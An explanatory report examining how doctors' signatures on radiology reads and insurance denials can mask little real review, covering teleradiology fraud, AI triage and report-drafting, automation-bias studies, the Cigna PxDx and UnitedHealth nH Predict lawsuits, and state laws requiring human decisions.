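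"Knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, and the government need not prove intent to defraud. A company that times its radiologists, finds one implausibly fast and keeps billing for his work will struggle to claim it didn't know. Companies therefore have an unfortunate incentive not to time them, since they would have less to explain, though refusing to look can itself count as deliberate ignorance.

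The law firm Reed Smith took the settlement as a warning to practices considering overseas preliminary reads to cope with the shortage of radiologists. It advised that the radiologist who gives the official interpretation must always read the images independently. That reasoning should apply equally to drafts written by software. A radiologist who approves a program's draft in 16 seconds and certifies the reading as their own work makes the same false statement as one who does this with a contractor's draft.

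This legal route is limited, however, because it depends on someone billing for a named professional's work. When a program moves a scan down the list or calculates a patient's risk, there may be no such bill to falsify.

### Who was in a position to notice

The hospitals that used Reddy's company received ordinary reports signed by a qualified doctor. Most of these hospitals had no full-time radiologist to read the scans again. Credentialing was little help, since Reddy was fully qualified. A hospital that checked his record after he was fined $85,000 in 2007 might have found the fine. Becker's Spine Review reports that he had admitted letting radiology assistants perform medical procedures when he practised in Alabama. The hospital would then have had a reason to ask how he used assistants in Atlanta, but it could have found out only from the company's own records and staff.

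The Radiology Group's customers repeatedly complained that Radiologist A had failed to mark reports as critical when a finding was urgent. The contractors in India could not apply that mark, so the American radiologist had to. A hospital could easily have taken a missing mark for one doctor's carelessness. The company had complaints from several customers and, from 2017, the approval times as well, but it kept giving him scans to read.

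Allison Lynes, the company's director of operations until 2018, and Jeffrey Zuckerman, a radiologist who had worked for it as a contractor, sued it in April 2019. They used a provision of the False Claims Act that lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf in return for a share of any money recovered. The conduct covered by the eventual settlement ended that July. The government formally joined the suit when it settled in March 2024, so customers waited almost five years after the suit was filed for an official account of how their reports had been produced.

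Hospitals could learn of such problems sooner if their contracts required the supplier to send, with each report, the times when the signer opened the images and approved the text. Hospitals could compare those times with the size of the scan, and they would have a copy of the log that the supplier could not destroy. But the log would have to cover every server through which a radiologist can open an image, or it would wrongly incriminate people, as the log in Atlanta may have done. Even a complete log would not detect a radiologist who opened each scan and looked away for two minutes.

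Investigators would still need witnesses. In Reddy's case these included the assistants who drafted the reports, and at least one of them gave evidence that helped him. If a program had written the drafts, there would have been no assistants to question, and the jury would have had to rely more on the logs.

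## AI that ranks scans and drafts radiology reports

Software can now do the drafting that Reddy's assistants and The Radiology Group's contractors did. Hospitals also use software to decide which scans a radiologist reads first, and in Europe they use it to report some normal scans that no radiologist reads. Radiology uses more AI than any other part of medicine. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine.

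### Programs that reorder the queue

A triage program examines a scan before any radiologist opens it. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Changi General Hospital in Singapore tested on chest X-rays. The program searches each X-ray for ten kinds of abnormality and gives it one of four priority levels. An X-ray showing a collapsed lung is marked critical, and one showing a nodule is marked urgent. An X-ray with none of the ten abnormalities is marked normal and goes to the bottom of the list, though radiologists still read every X-ray.

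Only the radiologist sees the AI's ranking. The FDA has cleared programs that rank scans, including one that looks for seven acute conditions such as bowel obstruction and pancreatitis, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Clearance to a2z Radiology AI for Unified-Triage*.

Reordering scans does not make the radiologist read faster, so if every scan takes the same time to read, each minute a flagged scan gains is added to the waits of the scans it overtakes. Suppose one radiologist has 40 head CTs waiting at midnight and needs six minutes for each. The fifth scan shows a bleed. In order of arrival, the radiologist would open it after 24 minutes. But the program misses the bleed and marks 12 of the scans behind it as urgent, so 16 scans are now ahead of it and the radiologist opens it after 96 minutes. If more flagged scans arrive before then, the wait grows.

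The radiologist then reports the bleed correctly, but 72 minutes late. A colleague who over-read the scan in the morning would agree with the report, and RADPEER would record a perfect score. Teleradiology's quality checks test whether a report is correct, so they would miss the delay.

How often this could happen depends on how much the program misses and how many scans it moves. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, ran a program for 11 weeks in Northwestern University's 12-hospital system without showing clinicians its alerts. It was meant to flag unexpected collapsed lungs that needed urgent attention. Radiologists' reports later showed 33 such cases, of which the program had flagged 24. Radiologists had described all but one of the nine it missed as small, suspected or uncertain, so those eight patients were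 probably among the ones who could most safely wait. The program also flagged only 78 of 97,651 X-rays, about one a day, so moving them ahead in the queue would hardly have delayed anyone else.

The program in Singapore moved far more scans up the list. It classed 45% of the X-rays as urgent or critical, so a patient whose abnormality it missed could wait behind nearly half the list. In an earlier test at the same hospital, its sensitivity (the share of relevant cases it picked up) was between 82% and 93%, depending on the urgency level.

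A program can also repeatedly miss findings in the same kinds of patient. *Recognising errors in AI implementation in radiology* (Stogiannos, Cuocolo and colleagues, 2025), a review of how radiology AI fails, cites research in which accuracy on head CTs depended on the type and number of bleeds and on whether the patient had had brain surgery. A triage program may therefore keep delaying patients with unusual bleeds, whereas a busy night delays patients more or less at random.

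The benefits of triage are hard to measure. In Singapore, the average time from the start of a reading session to the report on a critical X-ray fell from 711 minutes to 42. But the time for normal X-rays also fell, from 826 minutes to 88, and reordering alone cannot speed up both. The software also helped to write the reports, which explains some of the gain. Some may be an artefact, because the radiologists did the first session as part of their routine work and the second on saved copies of the same X-rays, four weeks later.

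A hospital can limit the harm by setting a maximum wait for every scan, whatever its rank. With a limit of 45 minutes, the patient in the example would have waited less than half as long. The hospital can also look up the scans on which a radiologist found something urgent that the program had not, as the Northwestern researchers did. Its audit log has to include each scan's rank to make this possible.

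### Programs that write the draft

At Northwestern, radiologists have also used software to draft reports in live care. When the technologist finishes an X-ray, the program receives the images, an earlier image for comparison, the reason for the examination and the name of the radiologist who will read them. Huang and colleagues trained the program on the hospital system's own reports, so the name presumably helps it match that radiologist's style. The draft is ready in about three seconds and appears in an optional template. The radiologist then edits the text and signs it.

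Other doctors got only the final text. Patients may not have known about the draft either, since the ethics board considered the data collection low-risk and waived their consent to the study. But the hospitals kept every draft in a database, along with the final report and the times.

The doctor who signs a report may also not know that AI drafted it. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a workflow in which the program runs on a separate computer, and radiologists copy its text into the reporting system and edit it there. Junior doctors normally prepare the first version of each report, and a senior doctor reviews and signs it. Unless the junior mentions the program, the senior could easily assume that the junior wrote the text.

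By June 2026, the FDA had not authorised any of the leading drafting tools for sale. *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026) reported that the FDA had given breakthrough designation to tools from Cognita and Aidoc. The designation brings more contact with the agency and a faster review, but it is not an approval. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) reports that Harrison.ai received it in late November for a tool that was still only for investigational use, and that only 16% of devices with the designation have ever been authorised.

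Radiologists already use these tools on patients, in research studies that ethics boards have approved. Radiology Partners, whose practices are among the users, owns Cognita. An executive at DeepHealth, another radiology AI company, told Palmer that deployment was moving especially fast in teleradiology and outpatient imaging.

Drafting programs are difficult for the FDA to test because it is used to testing software one finding at a time. In September 2026 it cleared a DeepHealth program that detects and marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). A drafting program may describe thousands of findings, along with their size, position and change since the last scan. Cognita's chief executive told Palmer that testing each one would be infeasible. Amy Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated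 more than ten such programs, said they were generally weak at measuring and locating findings and could still invent things.

If regulators cannot test every finding, they have to rely more on the radiologist who signs the report. Cognita's chief executive described that radiologist's new job as "just QA-ing, making edits, and reviewing statements". Safety therefore depends on how well radiologists notice the program's mistakes.

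### What radiologists do when the program is wrong

The best-known experiment is from 2023. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI product had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the share rated correctly fell to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% among those with moderate experience and 45.5% among the very experienced.

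These figures probably overstate the damage. They compare wrong advice with correct advice, which may itself have helped, so they do not show how the radiologists would have done with no advice. The imaginary AI was also wrong on 30% of cases, and few hospitals would keep a product with that error rate.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from England's breast screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with a commercial program that marked suspicious areas. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the program missed. The readers' median sensitivity for these cancers fell from 71% without the program to 39% with it.

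The program failed to mark the cancer in these cases, and the readers seem to have taken the missing mark as reassurance, although the program had not labeled these women healthy. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on these cases, 0.44 instead of 0.47, but such a small change can hardly account for the whole drop. The test set contained far more missed cancers than a screening clinic would see. Readers in a clinic would meet such misses only rarely and might be even less prepared for them.

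Wrong marks did less harm. On the 14 healthy mammograms that the program had marked, the readers correctly cleared 39% with its help and 21% without. A low suspicion score may have reassured them even though it came with a mark. In one example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers suspected cancer when they read a healthy mammogram unaided. The program then marked three areas but gave them suspicion scores of 35% or less, and only two readers still suspected cancer.

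Readers do not always reject false alarms so well. In another experiment, five radiologists read chest X-rays with AI, which made most of them more confident but did not improve overall accuracy. False alarms made some pairings of radiologist and program less accurate, according to EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy*. Still, a radiologist who sees a false mark knows where to look, but must search the whole image to find something the AI missed.

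The edits in Singapore fit this pattern. Radiologists removed at least one of the program's suggested findings from 46.7% of the X-rays and added a finding to only 3.1%. The low rate of additions may mean that the program missed very little or that the radiologists had stopped looking for what it missed. Sridharan and colleagues did not set out to measure accuracy, so their data cannot show which explanation is right.

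AI can improve radiologists' average accuracy while making its own mistakes harder to catch. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists found breast cancer more accurately with AI, and spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. That shift of attention helps when the program has marked the cancer, but it makes a cancer the program missed easier to overlook. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, cites a study in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists.

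*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* suggests that people check a machine more critically than a colleague. In screening where two readers examine each mammogram, the second reader had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision after a wrong AI reading as after a wrong human one. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because the program raised more false alarms at its chosen threshold. If readers really are more suspicious of machines, that is a reason to label AI drafts clearly, since readers cannot apply that suspicion to a draft they mistake for a junior colleague's.

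There is less evidence on full drafts than on marks and ratings. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) gave three readers 20 chest CTs, some with an ordinary template and some with a simulated AI draft. Half of the drafts contained one to three planted errors. With drafts, the median reporting time fell from 573 to 435 seconds. The final reports also contained slightly fewer important errors (0.27 per report against 0.38), but this difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment produced only 59 reports, too few to show whether readers let the planted errors through. Four of the seven researchers worked part-time for a radiology AI company.

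The Northwestern study is much larger and took place during routine patient care. Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported using drafts with 11,980 reported before they began using drafts. Reporting took an average of 160 seconds with drafts and 189 without. Radiologists later corrected 17 of the reports written with drafts and 16 of the others. These corrections include only errors that someone noticed, but the researchers also had colleagues rate 800 reports without knowing which had been written with a draft, and found no difference in accuracy.

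This is good evidence that drafts did not make reports much worse at Northwestern. It is weaker evidence that the radiologists caught the program's mistakes, because the drafts may have contained few serious ones and the radiologists could choose when to use a draft. They did edit heavily, making about three changes for every ten words of the draft in a typical chest report, but many of these changes may have been stylistic.

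### How much a final read catches

A second reading can catch most of what the first missed if the two readers miss different things. Curtis Langlotz gave Knowable Magazine the example of a program that finds 95% of lung nodules while radiologists find 90%. If their misses were unrelated, the two together would miss only one nodule in 200. That holds only if the radiologist searches as carefully as they would without the program.

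In an invented example, a program drafts 10,000 reports, and 400 (4%) contain an important error. A radiologist who interprets each scan before seeing the draft catches 60% of the errors, compared with 20% for a radiologist who reads the draft first.

| | Scan first, then draft | Draft first, then scan |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 240 | 80 |
| Errors in the signed reports | 160 (1.6%) | 320 (3.2%) |
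| Share of drafts corrected | 2.4% | 0.8% |

With the invented rates, reading the draft first doubles the number of errors that reach patients, although both sets of reports carry the same signature. The detection rates in the breast screening experiment, 71% and 39%, would leave 116 and 244 errors, also about double. The invented rates are also plausible for text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites one study in which doctors caught only a quarter to a third of planted errors and omissions, and another in which radiologists caught 61.8% of missing words on average.

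A hospital could reasonably accept even the weaker review for some purposes. Estimates of radiologists' error rates range from 3% to 5%, according to Knowable Magazine, so a review with a 3.2% error rate would be no worse than many unaided readings and would take less time. But treating the final read as a second opinion on the draft would be wrong. Although morning over-reads were not always independent either, those radiologists were checking someone else's finished work. A radiologist who edits a draft is checking it and writing their own report at the same time.

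The example also shows how a low correction rate can mislead a hospital. If its managers assume that radiologists catch 60% of errors, they will take 80 corrections to mean that the drafts contained about 133 errors, a third of the true number. Less careful reading therefore makes the program look more accurate. Nina Kottler, a radiologist and executive at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that she would talk to any radiologist who accepted 99 out of 100 results from a program known to be 95% accurate. In the example, the radiologist who reads the draft first accepts 99.2% of drafts that are 96% accurate, so a similar conversation would be justified. But to measure the drafts' accuracy, the hospital needs some scans to be read by people who have not seen the drafts.

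AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* suggests that safe use of AI may require radiologists to read the scan unaided and record their impression before they see the program's. According to AJMC (2026), this may also reduce the radiologist's malpractice risk, though researchers do not know whether that holds when the AI misses something.

Reporting software could withhold the draft until the radiologist has entered a one-line impression. Doing this for every scan would lose some of the time that drafting saves, but perhaps not all of it, since the radiologist could still use the draft to write the report. If that proved too slow, the software could withhold the draft for a random one in twenty scans, which would still give the hospital an unbiased estimate of how often radiologists and the AI disagree. It might also make radiologists more careful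 with the rest. Dratsch told RSNA that automation bias can decrease when users feel accountable for their own decisions. People are more likely to feel accountable if they know that someone compares their readings with the AI's.

### Normal scans that no radiologist reads

Oxipit's ChestLink reports some X-rays without a radiologist. Before the program goes live, Oxipit says it runs it on a hospital's past X-rays and reports, sometimes a couple of years' worth, to estimate how many normal X-rays it could identify with high certainty. Once a hospital runs it autonomously, ChestLink issues and signs off the reports on X-rays it finds normal and sends the rest to a radiologist with the suspected findings marked, according to Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*. Oxipit says the program may automate between 15% and 40% of daily reporting.

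No professional signs the reports on the cleared X-rays, and the radiologist does not see these X-rays on the list. The treating doctor and the patient receive a normal report and can tell that no one read the scan only if the hospital tells them. If it does, this design hides less than a drafting program does, because no doctor signs the software's report. A clinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, which takes 110,000 chest X-rays a year, uses ChestLink for routine check-ups. Healthy patients can go home soon after the scan, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*.

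ChestLink has a European certificate for autonomous use, in the second-highest of the EU's risk classes for medical devices. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced the first such certificate for breast screening. European programmes have two people read every mammogram, and Vara says about 97% are normal. Its program can now report the clearly normal ones without a radiologist, while at least one radiologist reads each of the others. The certificate does not cover women with symptoms. Constantin (2026) notes in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that the company's best-known study tested a different way of using the program, so it is only indirect evidence for this one. Seth writes in *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk -- it moves it to patients* that the United States approves AI systems only to support a doctor's decision.

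Some hospital leaders want to go further. "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment," said Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals. The best argument for replacing radiologists on normal scans is that the human check is weak. Suppose a program clears 10,000 X-rays and is wrong about 20 of them. A radiologist who sees the program's result first and catches 20% of its errors would find four. In Singapore, radiologists using AI took a median of 12 seconds for each normal X-ray. At that speed, the review would take 33 hours, or more than eight hours for each error found. In those 33 hours, the radiologist could report about 750 other X-rays at Northwestern's pace.

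Twelve seconds does not by itself show carelessness. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* cites a study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which radiologists took about 13 seconds to read normal ones even without AI. But if the review adds so little, the signature mostly gives patients the false impression that a doctor has made an independent judgment.

This argument depends on the program's error rate, which is hard to establish when errors are rare. Danish researchers tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients and estimated that it could remove up to 28% of the normal ones from radiologists' work. They found no major mistakes, AuntMinnie reported in 2023. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the true rate could still be about one in 500. It could be higher among the X-rays the program would clear, because those are only some of the 1,529.

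Seth, a radiologist who works for an AI company, objects that if no radiologist reads a scan, the hospital, the doctor who ordered it and the vendor can each dispute who is responsible for an error, and that vendors already disclaim responsibility for diagnosis. He is right that someone has to answer for the reading, but a hospital or vendor could accept responsibility in advance without having a radiologist glance at every normal X-ray. A radiologist who signs 10,000 reports with little chance of catching the errors can be blamed for them but does little to protect patients.

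A more serious loss is the running record of errors that practices using nighthawks got from second readings. When a program clears scans alone, no one checks its readings, and a missed cancer may come to light only when the patient returns with symptoms. The hospital could return a random sample of cleared X-rays to the radiologists' ordinary list without saying which they were. But if it sampled one in ten of the 10,000 cleared X-rays, the sample would contain only about two errors, and radiologists who caught 60% would find about one. That is too few for a single hospital to judge how well the program did that year, so the vendor or a regulator would have to pool results from many hospitals.

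## Insurance denials prepared by software and signed by doctors

A health insurer that wrongly refuses a claim keeps the money, whereas a radiologist who approves a program's draft without checking it saves time but gains nothing from the errors. Many US states require a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In disputes over Cigna and UnitedHealth, two of the country's largest insurers, the central question is whether doctors made these decisions or only signed what software had prepared.

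### How Cigna's doctors signed 300,000 denials

In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. The system compares the codes on each claim with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for particular illnesses. If they don't match, it sends the claim to a medical director as a proposed denial. The director signs the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds. The software is little more than a lookup table, so even a simple hidden component can decide a case.

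Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims, which would have taken about 40 hours at that pace. For prior authorisation, where a doctor asks the insurer to approve treatment in advance, Cigna allowed four minutes a case on its internal dashboards. At that rate, the 300,000 denials would have taken 20,000 hours. Medical directors complained to a colleague named Day that even four minutes was too little to do a good job, according to an article on the website of PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance.

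No one can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. An average can mislead when some cases need much less time than others, as it could with Reddy's X-rays, but there is also evidence against PxDx besides the timing. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led its development, told ProPublica that these claims were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that".

Cigna called ProPublica's description incorrect. It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that because the reviews took place after treatment, no one was denied care. In court it called the article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Cigna is right that these patients had already been treated, so the immediate harm to them was a bill.

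Cigna's own documents, however, show that it also used PxDx to refuse claims it had been paying. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, though it had been paying for every such test without review. Cigna added the test after officials estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million.

That is a saving of about $135 per denial. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, which a nurse screens and a doctor reviews, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. If doctors had really reviewed the claims, refusing them would probably have cost Cigna more than it saved.

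### What nH Predict predicts

UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans through which many older Americans receive their Medicare benefits. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages care after a hospital stay, including in skilled nursing facilities, which provide daily nursing or rehabilitation. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), naviHealth's nH Predict software compares a new patient with a database of about six million others. It estimates how long the patient will stay, how much they will recover and what help they will need at home.

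UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the company's process. About 2,000 care coordinators, including nurses and physical therapists, work with patients and facilities. They can approve further coverage but cannot refuse it. A coordinator who isn't sure that a stay is still necessary refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who applies Medicare's criteria to the patient's records without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators do use the tool to help choose when to review each patient's need for care.

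Even on this account, the tool can affect how long coverage lasts. Suppose two patients are recovering equally slowly, and nH Predict estimates 14 days for one and 21 for the other. If the coordinator follows the estimates, the first patient's coverage comes up for review a week earlier and could end a week earlier, even if naviHealth's medical directors decide both cases without relying on the tool. Triage software similarly affects when a radiologist reads each scan. UnitedHealth says that coordinators set the dates using their own clinical judgment, so nH Predict's effect may be small.

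The patients suing UnitedHealth allege that nH Predict in effect made the decisions. Some of the strongest public evidence comes from internal documents reported by the health news outlet STAT. According to Potter, they show that naviHealth aimed in 2023 to keep stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and that staff who missed this target risked discipline. One per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours, so the target presumably applied to an average over many patients. But a coordinator who let one patient stay an extra week would then have needed other patients to leave earlier than predicted, which is hard to reconcile with using the predictions only as information. UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to refuse care. A spokesperson said that it served "as a guide" for families and providers, according to the Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery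 in AI coverage denial case*.

A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and its nH Predict software in 2019, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, so the increase does not show how much the software contributed.

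### What patients and their doctors could see

Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor, had a blood test in 2021 that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. Its letter carried a medical director's signature and said the test was not "medically necessary." The vague wording made him suspect, correctly, that the director had not taken much care, but he had never heard of PxDx. A patient without medical training would have had less reason to be suspicious.

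Cigna says that after every PxDx denial, it sends the patient and the treating doctor a letter listing the services, the diagnosis codes and the coverage policy it applied. The doctor could use such a letter to correct a wrong code, but it would be less useful for finding out whether the medical director had opened the file.

Randall Rentsch, one of six patients who brought a class action against Cigna in California, received a letter indicating that PxDx had reviewed his claims. He says he learned what Cigna was doing only from ProPublica's article. He sued more than five years after the denial, but his plan allowed only three. Judge Dale Drozd, in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), held that the three-year limit applied to his claim for benefits unless exceptional circumstances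 justified extending it. Patients who find out late about hidden software may therefore lose the right to sue.

Three of the other plaintiffs made the opposite mistake by blaming PxDx for their denials. Cigna had no record of sending them PxDx letters. They offered no evidence to the contrary, and Drozd accepted that the system had not handled their claims. They could still challenge the denials but not the use of PxDx.

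nH Predict is hidden in a different way. UnitedHealth Group says that it gives the tool's estimates to nursing facilities, patients and families. They may therefore know what the software predicted and still be unable to tell whether the prediction influenced the date of a review or the decision to end coverage.

### The lawsuits in late 2026

No court has yet decided whether Cigna's doctors reviewed claims properly. Judge Drozd let the California case go ahead in March 2025 but dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits, with permission to amend them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and two of the six were still named plaintiffs. Both sides' lawyers agreed in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that,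 if the court approved the new timetable, the plaintiffs would apply by late October to represent a wider class. The existing timetable set the trial for November 2027. Another class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

The main case against UnitedHealth began in Minnesota in November 2023. Its lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. Potter reports that UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and that Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group acknowledges that appeals were made for him and that it did not cover his later care, but it denies liability.

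In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide on coverage, and a court can examine whether the company kept that promise without deciding whether Lokken needed more care.

In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the patients also argue that they overpaid for their insurance because they didn't get the human review they were promised. The government made a similar argument against the radiologists who signed without looking. In September, magistrate judge Shannon Elkins (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits courts' power to second-guess prices filed with a regulator.

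In March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on nH Predict's design and use, on the company's internal AI Review Board, and on how the company evaluated and paid the staff involved in these decisions. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code or underlying data. The personnel documents could well be more revealing, since they may show what happened to employees who departed from the predictions.

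In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), Elkins gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask for class certification and scheduled the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. In September she asked both sides to propose later deadlines. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

### Laws that require a human decision

When Cigna adopted PxDx, many states already required a doctor to review medical denials, but their laws left room for argument about what counted as review. A former executive who helped conceive the system told ProPublica that his team thought it might be in a legal grey zone, but Cigna's lawyers approved it. Maryland's insurance regulator said that a medical director who rubber-stamped the software's output would find it difficult to comply with state law.

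California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, forbids software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent professional must make that decision "by reviewing and considering" the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The law covers any "algorithm, or other software tool", which is broad enough to include a lookup table like PxDx. State regulators may inspect the software, but the law sets no minimum review time and no expected rate at which doctors overrule the software.

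SB 1120 would not have helped Lokken even if he had lived in California, because federal law largely overrides state regulation of Medicare Advantage. SB 1120 also does not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan.

For Medicare Advantage, federal rules require a physician or another professional with relevant expertise to review a medical denial before the plan issues it. CMS guidance from February 2024 addresses almost exactly what UnitedHealth's critics allege. A plan may use software to predict a patient's length of stay, but "that prediction alone cannot be used as the basis to terminate" care after a hospital stay. The plan must first reassess the patient's condition. A reviewer who is reluctant to contradict the prediction can still comply by reassessing the patient, because the guidance only prohibits terminating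 care based on the prediction alone.

Other states passed similar laws in 2025, and Nebraska's and Arizona's took effect in 2026. In January 2026, CMS also began using software to screen requests in traditional Medicare, through a six-state trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The trial covers selected services, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations. Private technology companies assess whether Medicare should pay, but only clinicians may recommend refusing payment.

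| Rule | What the human must do | Test of real review |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Decide "by reviewing and considering" the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances | None, though regulators may inspect the software |
| Medicare Advantage rules and guidance | Review each medical denial before the plan issues it, and reassess the patient before ending care | None |
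| Texas SB 815 | Make the denial, because software may not do so "wholly or partly" | None, though the regulator may audit the software's use |
| Nebraska LB 77 | Have some basis for a denial besides AI, which may not be the "sole basis" | None |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Review each denial individually, using "independent medical judgment" | None |
| WISeR | "Appropriately licensed clinicians" must make every recommendation not to pay | No minimum time or override rate |

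Texas has the strictest wording. A program that selects claims for denial arguably makes the decision "partly", even if a doctor signs the denial, but an insurer could reply that the program only suggests denials. Arizona's law describes the doctor's job better but gives regulators no simple way to tell whether the doctor has done it.

### When the signer's employer gains from speed

A doctor's signature protects patients only if the doctor has time and some reason to disagree. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases each had cleared. A law that requires a doctor's decision but doesn't define a review lets the employer set the pace, and the employer profits from both faster reviews and more denials.

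WISeR has the same weakness, because the companies receive a share of the money their reviews save. CMS adjusts the payments for performance, which may restrain the companies, but their clinicians still work for employers that earn more when Medicare covers less care.

Muney defends PxDx by arguing that manual review of every denial would be inefficient. Cigna would have to hire many more doctors, and he thinks everyone benefits when insurers avoid paying for unnecessary care. He has a point about cost, but that cost also protects patients. When reviewing a denial costs more than paying the claim, an insurer has good reason to pay, as Cigna once did with the nerve test. Signing denials in bulk removes that reason, though the denials still appear to reflect a doctor's judgment.

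A regulator could test whether doctors really review denials without setting a minimum review time. Cigna already counts each doctor's PxDx cases, so it should be able to record how often each one rejects a proposed denial. If that rate is near zero and outside reviewers reverse most of the denials that patients challenge, the software probably isn't very accurate and the doctors aren't catching its errors. A low rejection rate alone wouldn't show this, because the software could be very accurate.

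The regulator could then send a random sample of denials to independent doctors without waiting for complaints, since most patients who are denied never appeal. A sample of 300 would measure the share of wrong denials to within about six percentage points. At $300 a review, it would cost $90,000, a small fraction of the $2.4 million a year that Cigna expected to save on one test.

### Whether appeals can replace a second reading

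Van Terheyden appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records did not show a previously documented vitamin D deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer ruled that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid. The second Cigna doctor had at least considered his records, so human review was not enough to correct the mistake without a doctor who didn't work for Cigna.

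Few patients appeal. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. Potter reports that across all Medicare Advantage plans in 2023, patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of 3.2 million prior authorisation refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals.

The suit against UnitedHealth gives more extreme figures, with patients appealing about 0.2% of denials and winning about 90% of those appeals. The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate comes from the 90% figure. At these rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980. The patients who appealed probably had stronger cases than most, so the true error rate is likely lower. The 0.2% may not be specific to nH Predict, since Rogin, of the US television programme PBS News Hour, reported the same appeal rate for 49 million insurance denials in 2021.

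Overnight radiology patients got the morning over-read without asking for it, but an insurance appeal depends on a patient who may be ill, may not know that software was involved and may find it easier to pay a bill of a few hundred dollars. The Medicare Advantage figures imply that appeals reversed roughly 310,000 denials in 2023 and that 2.8 million went unchallenged. If only one in ten of the unchallenged denials was wrong, 280,000 wrong denials were left in place, nearly as many as appeals reversed.

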